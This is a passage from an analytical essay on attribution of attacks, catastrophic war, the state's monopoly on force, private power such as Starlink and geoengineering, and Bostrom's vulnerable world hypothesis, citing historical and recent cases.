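AI has made skill a poor clue to who is behind an intrusion, but other clues remain. Anthropic used language, methods and choice of targets to connect one operator with Russian intelligence, although an impostor can use AI to copy another country's patterns in all three. Attackers can also reveal information through carelessness, as one criminal Anthropic investigated did by leaving a server address and several passwords exposed. An AI company's records may also help, unless the attacker used an open-weight model.

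Lieber and Press's conclusion therefore holds best where a small actor needs something only a state can provide. If a group can make its weapon alone, there is no sponsor to deter. Governments can then be held responsible only for failing to notice the group, and even a diligent government will sometimes fail to.

### Afghanistan in 2001 and Pakistan in 2025

On 12 September 2001 NATO agreed to treat the previous day's attacks as an attack on all its members if the United States could prove they had come from abroad. The journalist Judy Dempsey reported that on 2 October an American official showed NATO's 19 ambassadors evidence linking the hijackers to al-Qaeda. Five days later the United States began bombing Afghanistan. In its letter to the Security Council that day, the United States (2001) cited "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda, with the Taliban's support, had played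 a central role, but admitted that there was "still much we do not know".

The United States held the Taliban responsible for supporting and sheltering the people behind the September 11 attacks, without claiming that the Taliban had ordered them, and most governments accepted this. But holding the Taliban responsible did not change their behaviour. When President Bush demanded that they hand over Osama bin Laden, they asked for proof and refused, even though they risked losing control of Afghanistan. No nuclear power was prepared to defend them, so nothing stopped the United States from removing them by force. They had lost power by December 2001, but they fought on and regained it in 2021.

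On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. According to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), India accused Pakistan, its nuclear-armed neighbour, of orchestrating the attack, while Pakistan denied this and called the attack a "false flag". A little-known group, the Resistance Front, claimed the attack but withdrew the claim four days later. India regards the group as a cover for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant organisation, and said its investigators had found communications leading to Pakistan. Before it acted, India published little evidence that outsiders could check. Pakistan offered to take part in a neutral inquiry, but India did not accept.

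India launched missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan on 7 May, 15 days after the attack. The United States had waited 26 days in 2001. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) reports that both sides then used drones, artillery and missiles, all with conventional warheads. BASIC calls it their most severe military confrontation since the war of 1971. The fighting ended on 10 May with an agreement reached over a military hotline. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) also credits diplomacy, mainly by the United States, though India insists that the two militaries settled the matter themselves. BASIC adds that each government had a version of events that let it save face. Each could tell its public that it had won, which probably made stopping easier.

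The United States persuaded 18 allies with its evidence in 2001, but India did not have to persuade any other country in 2025. A claim of sponsorship may be correct without public proof, and Lashkar-e-Taiba's history in Pakistan made India's suspicion reasonable. But two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Any group that wants India and Pakistan to fight now has reason to think that a terrorist attack in India could make them do so.

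### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between states that a third party sets off. Cold War strategists such as Herman Kahn worried that a smaller nuclear power might provoke the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other. A small group may have done something similar in June 1914, when young Bosnian Serbs with weapons from Serbian officers murdered the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. The murder was hardly enough to cause the war by itself, since influential people in Vienna had wanted a war with Serbia for years.

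Suppose that countries A and B are close to war over an island, and A's generals expect B to begin by cutting the power to A's naval ports. Six people who want both countries to collapse cause a blackout at the largest port, imitating the software and working hours of B's hackers so that B appears responsible. B denies involvement, but A would expect a guilty government to do the same. A's commanders fear losing their ships if they wait, so they retaliate by disabling B's coastal radar. B's leaders know they did not cause the blackout, and they conclude that A invented the incident as an excuse to strike first. Each side is now responding to the other, so the conflict can continue without further action by the six people.

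A's mistake could be a reasonable one. Suppose that a real attack by B would leave traces like these 80 per cent of the time, and that attacks by others used to leave them only 5 per cent of the time. If A's analysts initially thought B was as likely as not to be responsible, the traces would make them 94 per cent sure. If AI allows others to produce the same traces 40 per cent of the time, the analysts should be only 67 per cent sure. But during a crisis they might start out 80 per cent sure that B is responsible, and the same weak evidence would then make them 89 per cent sure, mostly because of what they already believed. An impostor has good reason to wait for a crisis, so the analysts should not treat the timing as strong evidence against B.

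Governments do not always react this way. In 2008 gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not attack Pakistan. Still, a false report can nearly trigger military action even if no enemy planted it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells a September CNN report about the US-Iran conflict. An American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and had the mission called off. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

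### Ways to prevent a mistaken war

A week after CNN's report, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they also agreed to hold regular talks on the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. By 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel, which they meant for serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Huxiu reports that the governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

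That scope fits an accident at a laboratory better than an attack by an unknown group. If such a group attacked an American port with a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing might know no more about it than Washington. A channel would at least let Beijing say so within minutes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before they face an emergency, which makes sense because officials are more likely to believe people they already know. But India and Pakistan's experience suggests that expectations should be modest. They had had a military hotline for decades and used it to arrange the ceasefire, but it didn't prevent the strikes.

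A denial is more convincing if it comes with something a guilty government would hesitate to give. B could hand over server records or let A's investigators question its officials. In 1914 Serbia accepted most of Austria-Hungary's demands but refused to let Austrian officials take part in the investigation in Serbia. Governments could agree on such procedures in advance, when accepting them would look less like surrender. AI companies could also agree to preserve an attacker's records and share them with both sides.

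Resolution 1540 already invites stronger states to help countries that cannot police their own territory. Such help is slower than bombing, but it addresses the lack of policing capacity and does not give the host government a reason to fight back.

Lieber and Press recommended that American officials stop understating their ability to trace attacks, since doubts about it weaken deterrence. This is good advice for discouraging states from sponsoring attacks, but it creates a problem if someone is trying to frame another country. A government that has boasted that it always finds the culprit will struggle to tell a frightened public that it does not yet know. It can wait more easily if the attack has done little lasting damage. In the imagined crisis, A's commanders would be under much less pressure to retaliate if the port had its own generators and the ships could leave during a blackout.

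## The state's monopoly on force

A government that cannot identify an attacker or stop the next attack is failing at one of its most basic tasks. Writers on cheap weapons often conclude that the state is in decline, but this conclusion combines three separate claims: that private people have more powerful weapons, that the state can no longer protect its population, and that people no longer accept its right to rule.

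Each of these can be true without the others. American civilians own more guns than there are Americans, yet no private force could hold American territory against the US Army for long. During the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, the British government could not stop German bombers from killing more than 40,000 civilians, but few people questioned its right to command. In 1989, the East German state had nearly all the weapons, and no terrorists or foreign armies were attacking its citizens. East Germans stopped accepting its rule anyway, and within a year the country no longer existed.

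Under Weber's definition, a state can lose its monopoly on force by losing either control over the use of force or people's acceptance of its right to that control. Better weapons in private hands leave people unprotected only if defences fall behind. Unprotected people turn against the state only if they blame it, and usually only if someone else seems able to protect them better.

### Arguments that the monopoly is eroding

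The political scientist John Herz made an early version of the argument about nuclear weapons. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he wrote that the nation-state's function as the "basic protective unit" had become doubtful. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains the reasoning, mostly from a book Herz published in 1959. A state could claim authority over a territory because it had a "hard shell" of defences that an enemy had to break through to reach the people inside. Blockades, propaganda and bombers had weakened the shell, and nuclear weapons bypassed it. A state that could not shield its territory had lost its main reason for existing.

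Herz later thought this essay somewhat rash, and in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968) he took back part of it and pointed to signs of a "new territoriality", although he doubted that it would last. The United Nations has grown from 82 member states in 1957 to 193, so losing the shell did not end the demand for states. One reason is that governments replaced the shell with deterrence. Deterrence works much less well against a hidden cell, so Herz's argument may apply better to small actors than it did to the nuclear powers.

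In *The Future of Violence*, the legal scholars Wittes and Blum (2015) applied a similar argument to individuals. They asked how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". In such a world, they argued, borders no longer mark the limits of a state's authority or vulnerability, and governments are no longer solely responsible for security. They drew on Thomas Hobbes and other Enlightenment thinkers, who held that people give up some liberty to a state strong enough to protect them. Wittes and Blum concluded that national governments will lose their legitimacy if they can no longer protect their people.

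This may be a good account of what a state owes its citizens, but it does not predict very well how they react to an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Mind Games* (2026) compares two attacks from 2004. In March, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish voters removed the governing party days later, and the new government withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. In September, more than 330 people died after militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and President Putin's control became stronger. Both states had failed to protect people. Spaniards responded through an election, which uses the state's authority rather than rejecting it. Many were also angry that ministers had blamed Basque separatists for the bombs. A single failure is a weak test, though, and citizens might well reject the state's authority if it failed to protect them every month for years.

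In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, was more concerned with how weapons spread. She distinguished closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, to which states restrict access, from open ones, which the public can buy, copy and adapt. The Kalashnikov rifle began as a closed technology and became an open one. Soviet leaders kept it secret at first and would not supply it to North Korea during the Korean War. Later they traded it for influence, several of their allies built factories for it, and Yugoslavia copied it. Rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 per cent after 1950, according to figures from the book that Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) repeat in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews with a reply by Cronin.

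Cronin warned that the rifle was only one cause of this change. The end of the European empires and the arms that both superpowers gave to rebels probably explain much of it. Even when rebels win, they usually take over the state and claim the monopoly on force for themselves. In Mozambique, whose flag shows a Kalashnikov, the movement that fought Portugal for independence has governed ever since.

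Drones and AI might have a different effect, because a group that uses them may not need to rule anyone. The Brookings Institution forecasts that armed groups will need much less land and labour over the next two decades. Insurgents and cartels have held territory largely because it gave them people to tax, crops to sell and smuggling routes. Online fraud and ransom demands can now bring in more than taxing a district. Making synthetic drugs takes a few basements and hundreds of workers, while growing coca or opium poppies took tens of thousands. Some Brazilian gangs already print their own rifles. Groups that want a state of their own will still fight for land, and others will want a refuge that police can't reach.

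If the forecast is right, such groups will be harder for states to locate and stop, but they will also be less able to compete with states for people's loyalty. Many armed groups have won support by employing people who could not find legal work. Brookings expects groups with fewer jobs to offer to lose much of this support and rely more on coercion. A gang of thirty people with drones and stolen data could do great harm in a city even if no one there regarded it as their government.

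### Why states may become stronger

States can buy the same tools as small actors and have far more money. One reviewer, Deborah Avant, objected that Cronin treated the choice as between order and anarchy, and so neglected how technology helps states do harm. Cronin replied that her book was about private groups but also described abuses by states, including the use of a Gatling gun against striking steelworkers in Pennsylvania in 1892. Her reply answers the charge of bias, but leaves open whether states or their opponents will gain more from the new tools.

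Money helps a state less when it has to guard many targets. If a group can spend $1 million attacking any one of 1,000 electricity substations, the state would have to spend $1 billion to match that sum at every substation. But the cost of finding the group does not depend on the number of substations. States therefore have their greatest advantage in intelligence and policing, which are also where AI saves the most labour. If one person can watch 20 screens, a city with 10,000 street cameras needs 500 people watching at any moment, or 1,500 over three shifts. Software that picks out scenes worth checking might reduce that to a few dozen.

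The New Atlantis essay presents a thought experiment in which the outcome depends on how capable a state already is. It compares the nation-state to the Catholic Church, which lost much of Europe in the Reformation but became more centralised and better organised in what remained. Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia would use AI to tighten their borders and monitor their populations, while weak states would keep their names and flags but stop providing security. Such a split is plausible because weak states already have trouble policing their territory.

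A state that needs fewer people to enforce its rule also needs fewer people to accept it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not fire on them. The government depended on thousands of men who might refuse an order. A government that could police the same crowd with drones and a small loyal staff would have had less to fear from refusal. It could keep control long after its people stopped believing in its right to rule, which is one reason some critics of surveillance fear permanent dictatorship.

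### The dynamite attacks of 1880–1914

People had a similar argument about dynamite in the late nineteenth century. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, mainly for mining and construction. Competitors soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that industry wanted. Armies found it unsuitable for their guns, so terrorists learned to use it before soldiers did.

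Anarchists used dynamite, pistols and daggers for what they called "propaganda by the deed", violence intended to inspire a revolt. *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009) counts attacks in 16 countries. Outside Russia, anarchists killed at least 160 people between 1880 and 1914, or about five a year. Anarchists and former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government between 1894 and 1912. Most attackers had no large organisation behind them, although newspapers described a worldwide conspiracy. *The Pre-1914 Anarchist "Lone Wolf" Terrorist and Governmental Responses* (Jensen, 2014) discusses how far these decades were the classic age of the lone attacker.

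An Italian anarchist's murder of Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland led to the first international conference against terrorism, held in Rome in November and December 1898. The French ambassador thought its final agreement was worthless, but police officials also held two secret meetings there and agreed to share more information. *The Anarchism Conference*, a telegram printed in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported a proposal for a bureau to link national police forces "independently of diplomacy". The conference also encouraged countries to extradite people who assassinated heads of state, and to adopt a standard method of describing faces so that police could recognise suspects from abroad.

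States expanded their police in the years that followed. Italy sent officers to recruit informers among Italian emigrants in New York, Buenos Aires, London and elsewhere. In 1902, after an anarchist killed President McKinley, the US Secret Service took full-time responsibility for protecting the president. Ten states signed a secret agreement in St Petersburg in 1904 on expelling anarchists and exchanging information about them, though Britain, France, Italy and the United States did not sign. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck and the Italian prime minister Francesco Crispi exploited the fear of attacks to pass laws they later used against socialist parties, which did not support terrorism.

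So people with a powerful new weapon gave most European states reasons to grow, rather than weakening them. But Jensen doubts that the police were the main reason the attacks declined. Good intelligence prevented some attacks, while harsh repression often provoked revenge. After 1900 Italy allowed unions and strikes, which gave discontented workers another outlet, and its leaders treated anarchist attackers as ordinary criminals or as mentally ill. Spain tortured prisoners and crushed strikes, and the violence there continued. Police work could also backfire, as it did in 1902, when an Italian informer in London used police money to buy a revolver and travel to Brussels, where he shot at King Leopold of Belgium.

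Russia is the main exception to the low death toll. Political killings there reached about 4,000 in 1906 and 1907, and anarchists may have committed at least half of them. These killings followed the revolution of 1905, when central authority temporarily collapsed. Here a weak state led to mass terrorism, whereas theories of erosion usually assume that terrorism weakens the state.

The comparison with dynamite is only partly reassuring, because governments had decades to learn from attacks that usually killed a few people at a time. They would not have that chance if the first successful attack killed a million.

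### Starlink and the war in Ukraine

Private actors can have power over a state without using weapons. Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications and helps it operate drones. SpaceX has no army and does not claim a right to rule anyone, so Ukraine's monopoly on force is formally intact. But Ukraine cannot use its forces effectively if the connection fails.

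Musk appears to have restricted Starlink during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. Three anonymous sources familiar with the order told Reuters that he had instructed a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to the Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* adds that the area was near the town of Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. Russia still withdrew from the city of Kherson that November, so the order did not decide the campaign.

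SpaceX's choices have also hurt Russia. Starlink was never officially on sale there, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men. By the end of 2025 they were attaching them to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals, and on 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off the rest. TechSpot reported that Musk had already posted that the company's steps against unauthorised Russian use appeared to have worked. According to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026), Russian units had to rely mainly on older equipment for several days. By 9 February they were receiving large numbers of terminals for two Russian satellite networks.

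Ukraine had no such replacement when its own access failed eight months later. On 13 October its government said that someone had throttled its Starlink service (Reed, 2026, *Throttling Ukraine’s Starlink access heightens concerns over Musk*). The limits also affected Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reported that for much of the month the limits disrupted battlefield communications and made some of Ukraine's best interceptor drones practically useless. *Ukraine’s Satellite Disruption Exposes a Central Risk of Modern Warfare* (Schneid, 2026) described the episode as a warning about whom armies can trust to keep wartime technology running.

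It is less clear whose power the October limits demonstrated, though they affected Ukrainian soldiers the same way whoever was responsible. According to The Jerusalem Post opinion article *Elon Musk, Starlink, and Ukraine*, President Trump and Musk started casting blame almost as soon as Ukrainian officials disclosed the limits. If Musk chose to impose them, a private owner interfered in a war between states, but if Washington wanted them, the United States was using a company to pressure a partner, which is a much more familiar kind of power.

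Averre points out that a satellite connection differs from a tank or a shell because the supplier has to keep providing it, and so keeps control over where and when it works. Ukraine has begun to build its own network, but it relied on a SpaceX rocket to put the first satellite into orbit on 1 October. The satellite passed its tests later that month.

### Private firms and the climate

A company could one day affect every country by cooling the planet. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where the resulting particles reflected sunlight and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or more. Aircraft could deliberately produce a similar effect. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme to offset part of future warming would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15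 years, which several billionaires could pay for, at least for a while.

Two start-ups have shown an interest in solar geoengineering. In 2022 the American company Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying tiny amounts of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, a more ambitious Israeli-American company, had raised about $75 million by late 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. It says it would deploy them only for governments.

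Its customers would therefore be states, and a company that tried to act alone would have trouble hiding. Smith and Wagner calculated that even the first year would take about 4,000 flights by airliner-sized aircraft at unusual altitudes, too many to keep secret. The aircraft would also need runways, which the host government could close. The greater danger is that one government would welcome such a company and others would object. A country that suffered a drought might blame the flights, whether or not they had caused it, and would then have a dispute with the host state.

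A programme that ran for years would also give its operator a form of power similar to Starlink's. If the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had been preventing would arrive within a few years, much faster than it would have without the programme. Other countries would therefore depend on the operator to continue, even if they had never agreed to the programme.

### The technopolar thesis

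The best-known account of corporate power is *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 Foreign Affairs essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer. The Cold War world was bipolar, with two leading states. Bremmer argued that the world was becoming "technopolar", because a few technology companies now rival states as centres of power. They exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they build, setting the rules and deciding who may take part. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts without an order from any court or government.

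Within weeks, the political scientist Stephen Walt replied in Foreign Policy that such companies would not remake the global order. Their offices, staff and data centres are all in some state's territory, and that state can tax them, arrest their managers or withdraw their licences. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised them. Governments can also take over a company's equipment in an emergency. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its navy took control of private wireless stations. SpaceX needs American licences to operate its satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

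These powers have limits. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court made the government return them within two months. Seizing a modern technology company might also yield less than seizing a steel mill. Starlink's satellites last about five years, so a government that took over the network would need the engineers and rockets to replace them.

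The reply is much stronger for some states than for others. The United States could probably force SpaceX to keep a service running, while Ukraine cannot reach the satellites and has few SpaceX assets to seize. Countries with large markets have some influence. In 2024 a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's bank accounts during a dispute with Musk's social network X. Starlink first refused to block X in Brazil, then agreed within days. A country fighting for its survival is in a worse position to make such threats because it would suffer first if the service stopped.

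Bremmer returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Technopolar Paradox*, which warned that corporate and state power were merging in the United States. The quarrel over Ukraine's satellite access shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The companies Bremmer described have made governments that rely on them less independent, but they may well have increased the power of governments that can command them.

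## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Small actors have never had nuclear weapons, largely because the material for a bomb is very hard to make, which is a fact of physics that nobody planned. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make, and whether some future invention might be just as destructive and much easier to build. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

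### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world where the bomb needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

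In this imagined history, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret. He wants other physicists to stop publishing, but explaining why would reveal the secret, and few would listen without a reason. Physics keeps advancing, and soon any inventive science student could work out the method. So Szilard and Albert Einstein take the problem to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality.

Suppose Roosevelt bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. He can't explain the ban in public without revealing the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs have time to wonder what danger could justify the ban. Some guess correctly. A few tell colleagues to impress them, or publish the method because they think the ban is wrong. Even if no American talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery.

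Once bombs have destroyed a few cities, governments try to remove the materials instead. They cannot do without metal, but they can ban glass and seize batteries. Broken glass still lies around for years, and some people hide their batteries. Police raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen still destroy many cities, and the survivors abandon the rest and live without electricity. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins. The danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

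### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
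- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Every state tries to prevent murder through policing, but none succeeds completely. A society can survive this as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

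Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing and governance. He thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

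The hypothesis is hard to test because it gives no date. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, pointed out that it also concerns all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. A long run of harmless inventions would not refute it, and one disaster would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen proposed a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Both hypotheses could be true if, for example, a technology was bound to kill two billion people but left the rest able to rebuild.

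### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Why devastation follows |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them will |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up |
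| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger |

A safe first strike is one that the victim cannot answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible future case in which a nuclear state builds a missile defence so effective that it no longer needs to fear retaliation. A leading power that expected its rivals to build such a defence might attack before it lost its advantage. In the speculative strangelet scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the whole planet into another form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one ingredient would behave.

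Small actors matter most for Type-1, the only type that depends on people with very unusual motives. States could launch a first strike out of ordinary fear, and people could overheat the planet by doing what is convenient. The types can also combine, since a small group might set off a war between two states that each feared the other would strike first.

### How ease and destructiveness trade off

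A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes a moderate amount of harm extremely easy, or an extreme amount of harm moderately easy. Bostrom illustrates this with two imagined weapons. With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. With "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that kills billions in a single release.

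If ten teams a year succeeded and each bomb killed 50,000 people, nuclear terrorists would kill half a million people a year, far more than all terrorists kill now. After ten years the total would be 5 million, still a small fraction of the 1.2 billion threshold. With the biological agent, the first team to succeed would pass that threshold by itself. Bostrom thinks the moderately easy bomb might not count as a civilisational vulnerability, although it would make a group such as Aum Shinrikyo much more dangerous. He expects the biological agent would probably destroy civilisation within a few years.

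In the original easy nukes scenario, by contrast, nobody could devastate civilisation alone, because one person would struggle to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people might each destroy one city without ever having met. Bostrom expects this for reasons close to the simple model of capable people and their yearly chance of attacking. He argues that any very large population will include someone willing to commit almost any act, and that the first attack would give everyone the idea.

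Current technology seems to be well short of even the moderately easy case, judging by the failure of Aum's biological programme.

### The argument by elimination

Bostrom then considers what could protect a world where such a technology exists. He rejects all but two of the options as general solutions.

Halting technology altogether would mean stopping inventive work everywhere, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing down particular fields is more sensible. It would be foolish, for example, to develop a cheaper way to enrich uranium just to lower electricity bills slightly. But if attack stays easier than defence, a delay only postpones the danger.

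Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type-1 risk. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce it by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be about as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

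Suppose, for example, that the residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, and that all of them attack. Suppose also that the number of attackers needed is between one and 8,000, and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. Cutting the residual to 4,000 then helps only if more than 4,000 attackers are needed. The chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Even cutting the residual to 80 people would remove only about half of the risk.

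This calculation assumes that everyone in the residual can use the weapon and does. If only a few thousand specialists could use it, and attacks were rare, halving the share of them who would attack would nearly halve the yearly risk. Bostrom acknowledges that a new biological technique might require special training and equipment for its first few years, and that screening applicants to the relevant laboratories could then reduce the risk significantly. His figure of 5 to 10 per cent therefore applies to a weapon that almost anyone can use.

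Secrecy fails for the same reasons Szilard's attempt at it failed, and scientists have little practice at it. When some of them tried to hold back research on bird flu, the dispute probably drew more attention to the results than publication would have. Restricting materials works well if the attacker needs something rare, but fails if the ingredients are as common as glass. Deterrence fails because some members of the apocalyptic residual would attack even if they were certain to get caught. Greater caution in one laboratory helps little if careless laboratories later do the same work.

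The remaining options are preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. Bostrom thinks some dangers would require both. If one person could start an epidemic that killed billions, any country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

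Bostrom's elimination of the other measures is less conclusive than it looks, because he asks whether each one could cope with every black ball by itself. He accepts that policing fails this test too, since it would not stop two governments from attacking each other. He then finds that policing and governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities, but he never assesses the rejected measures in combination.

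### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the paper. Many people in the technology industry were then warning that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. Hanson was sceptical, and had "yet to see anyone show a data series" with such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of how lethal weapons are in theory rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

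A similar measure looks more alarming. *The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010) reports that the greatest number of people a weapon can kill in an hour rose by a factor of 60 million in a century. This is compatible with Sandberg's finding, because it measures what the deadliest weapon can do, regardless of who can afford it.

Hanson also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. That is probably too strong, since an airline co-pilot killed 149 other people in 2015 by deliberately crashing a plane. Still, an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre might once have killed about as many.

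More recent evidence supports the warnings in one field, computer intrusion, where the lone activist in Anthropic's 2026 cases did the work of a team. But this is a single case in which nobody died, so it isn't the data series Hanson wanted.

Hanson's doubt counts against the claim that the danger has been growing steadily, but it counts less against Bostrom's argument, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery at some point in the future. No one could have predicted the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of the largest bombs up to 1944. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, speaking as an expert in explosives, called the atomic bomb a foolish project that would never work. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but the bomb depended on discoveries only a few years old.

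Nielsen argues that catastrophe could be easy to cause even though it hasn't happened by accident, because accidents try out very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, since carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once they had learned enough chemistry to ignite the sand, the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example illustrates how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but it is not evidence that ours is.

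### The case for stronger governance

Hanson also objected to the remedy. He worried that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. Some unlikely disasters would call for more government and others for less, and weighing them against each other is very difficult. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because they are well known. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits should also look for unfamiliar drawbacks.

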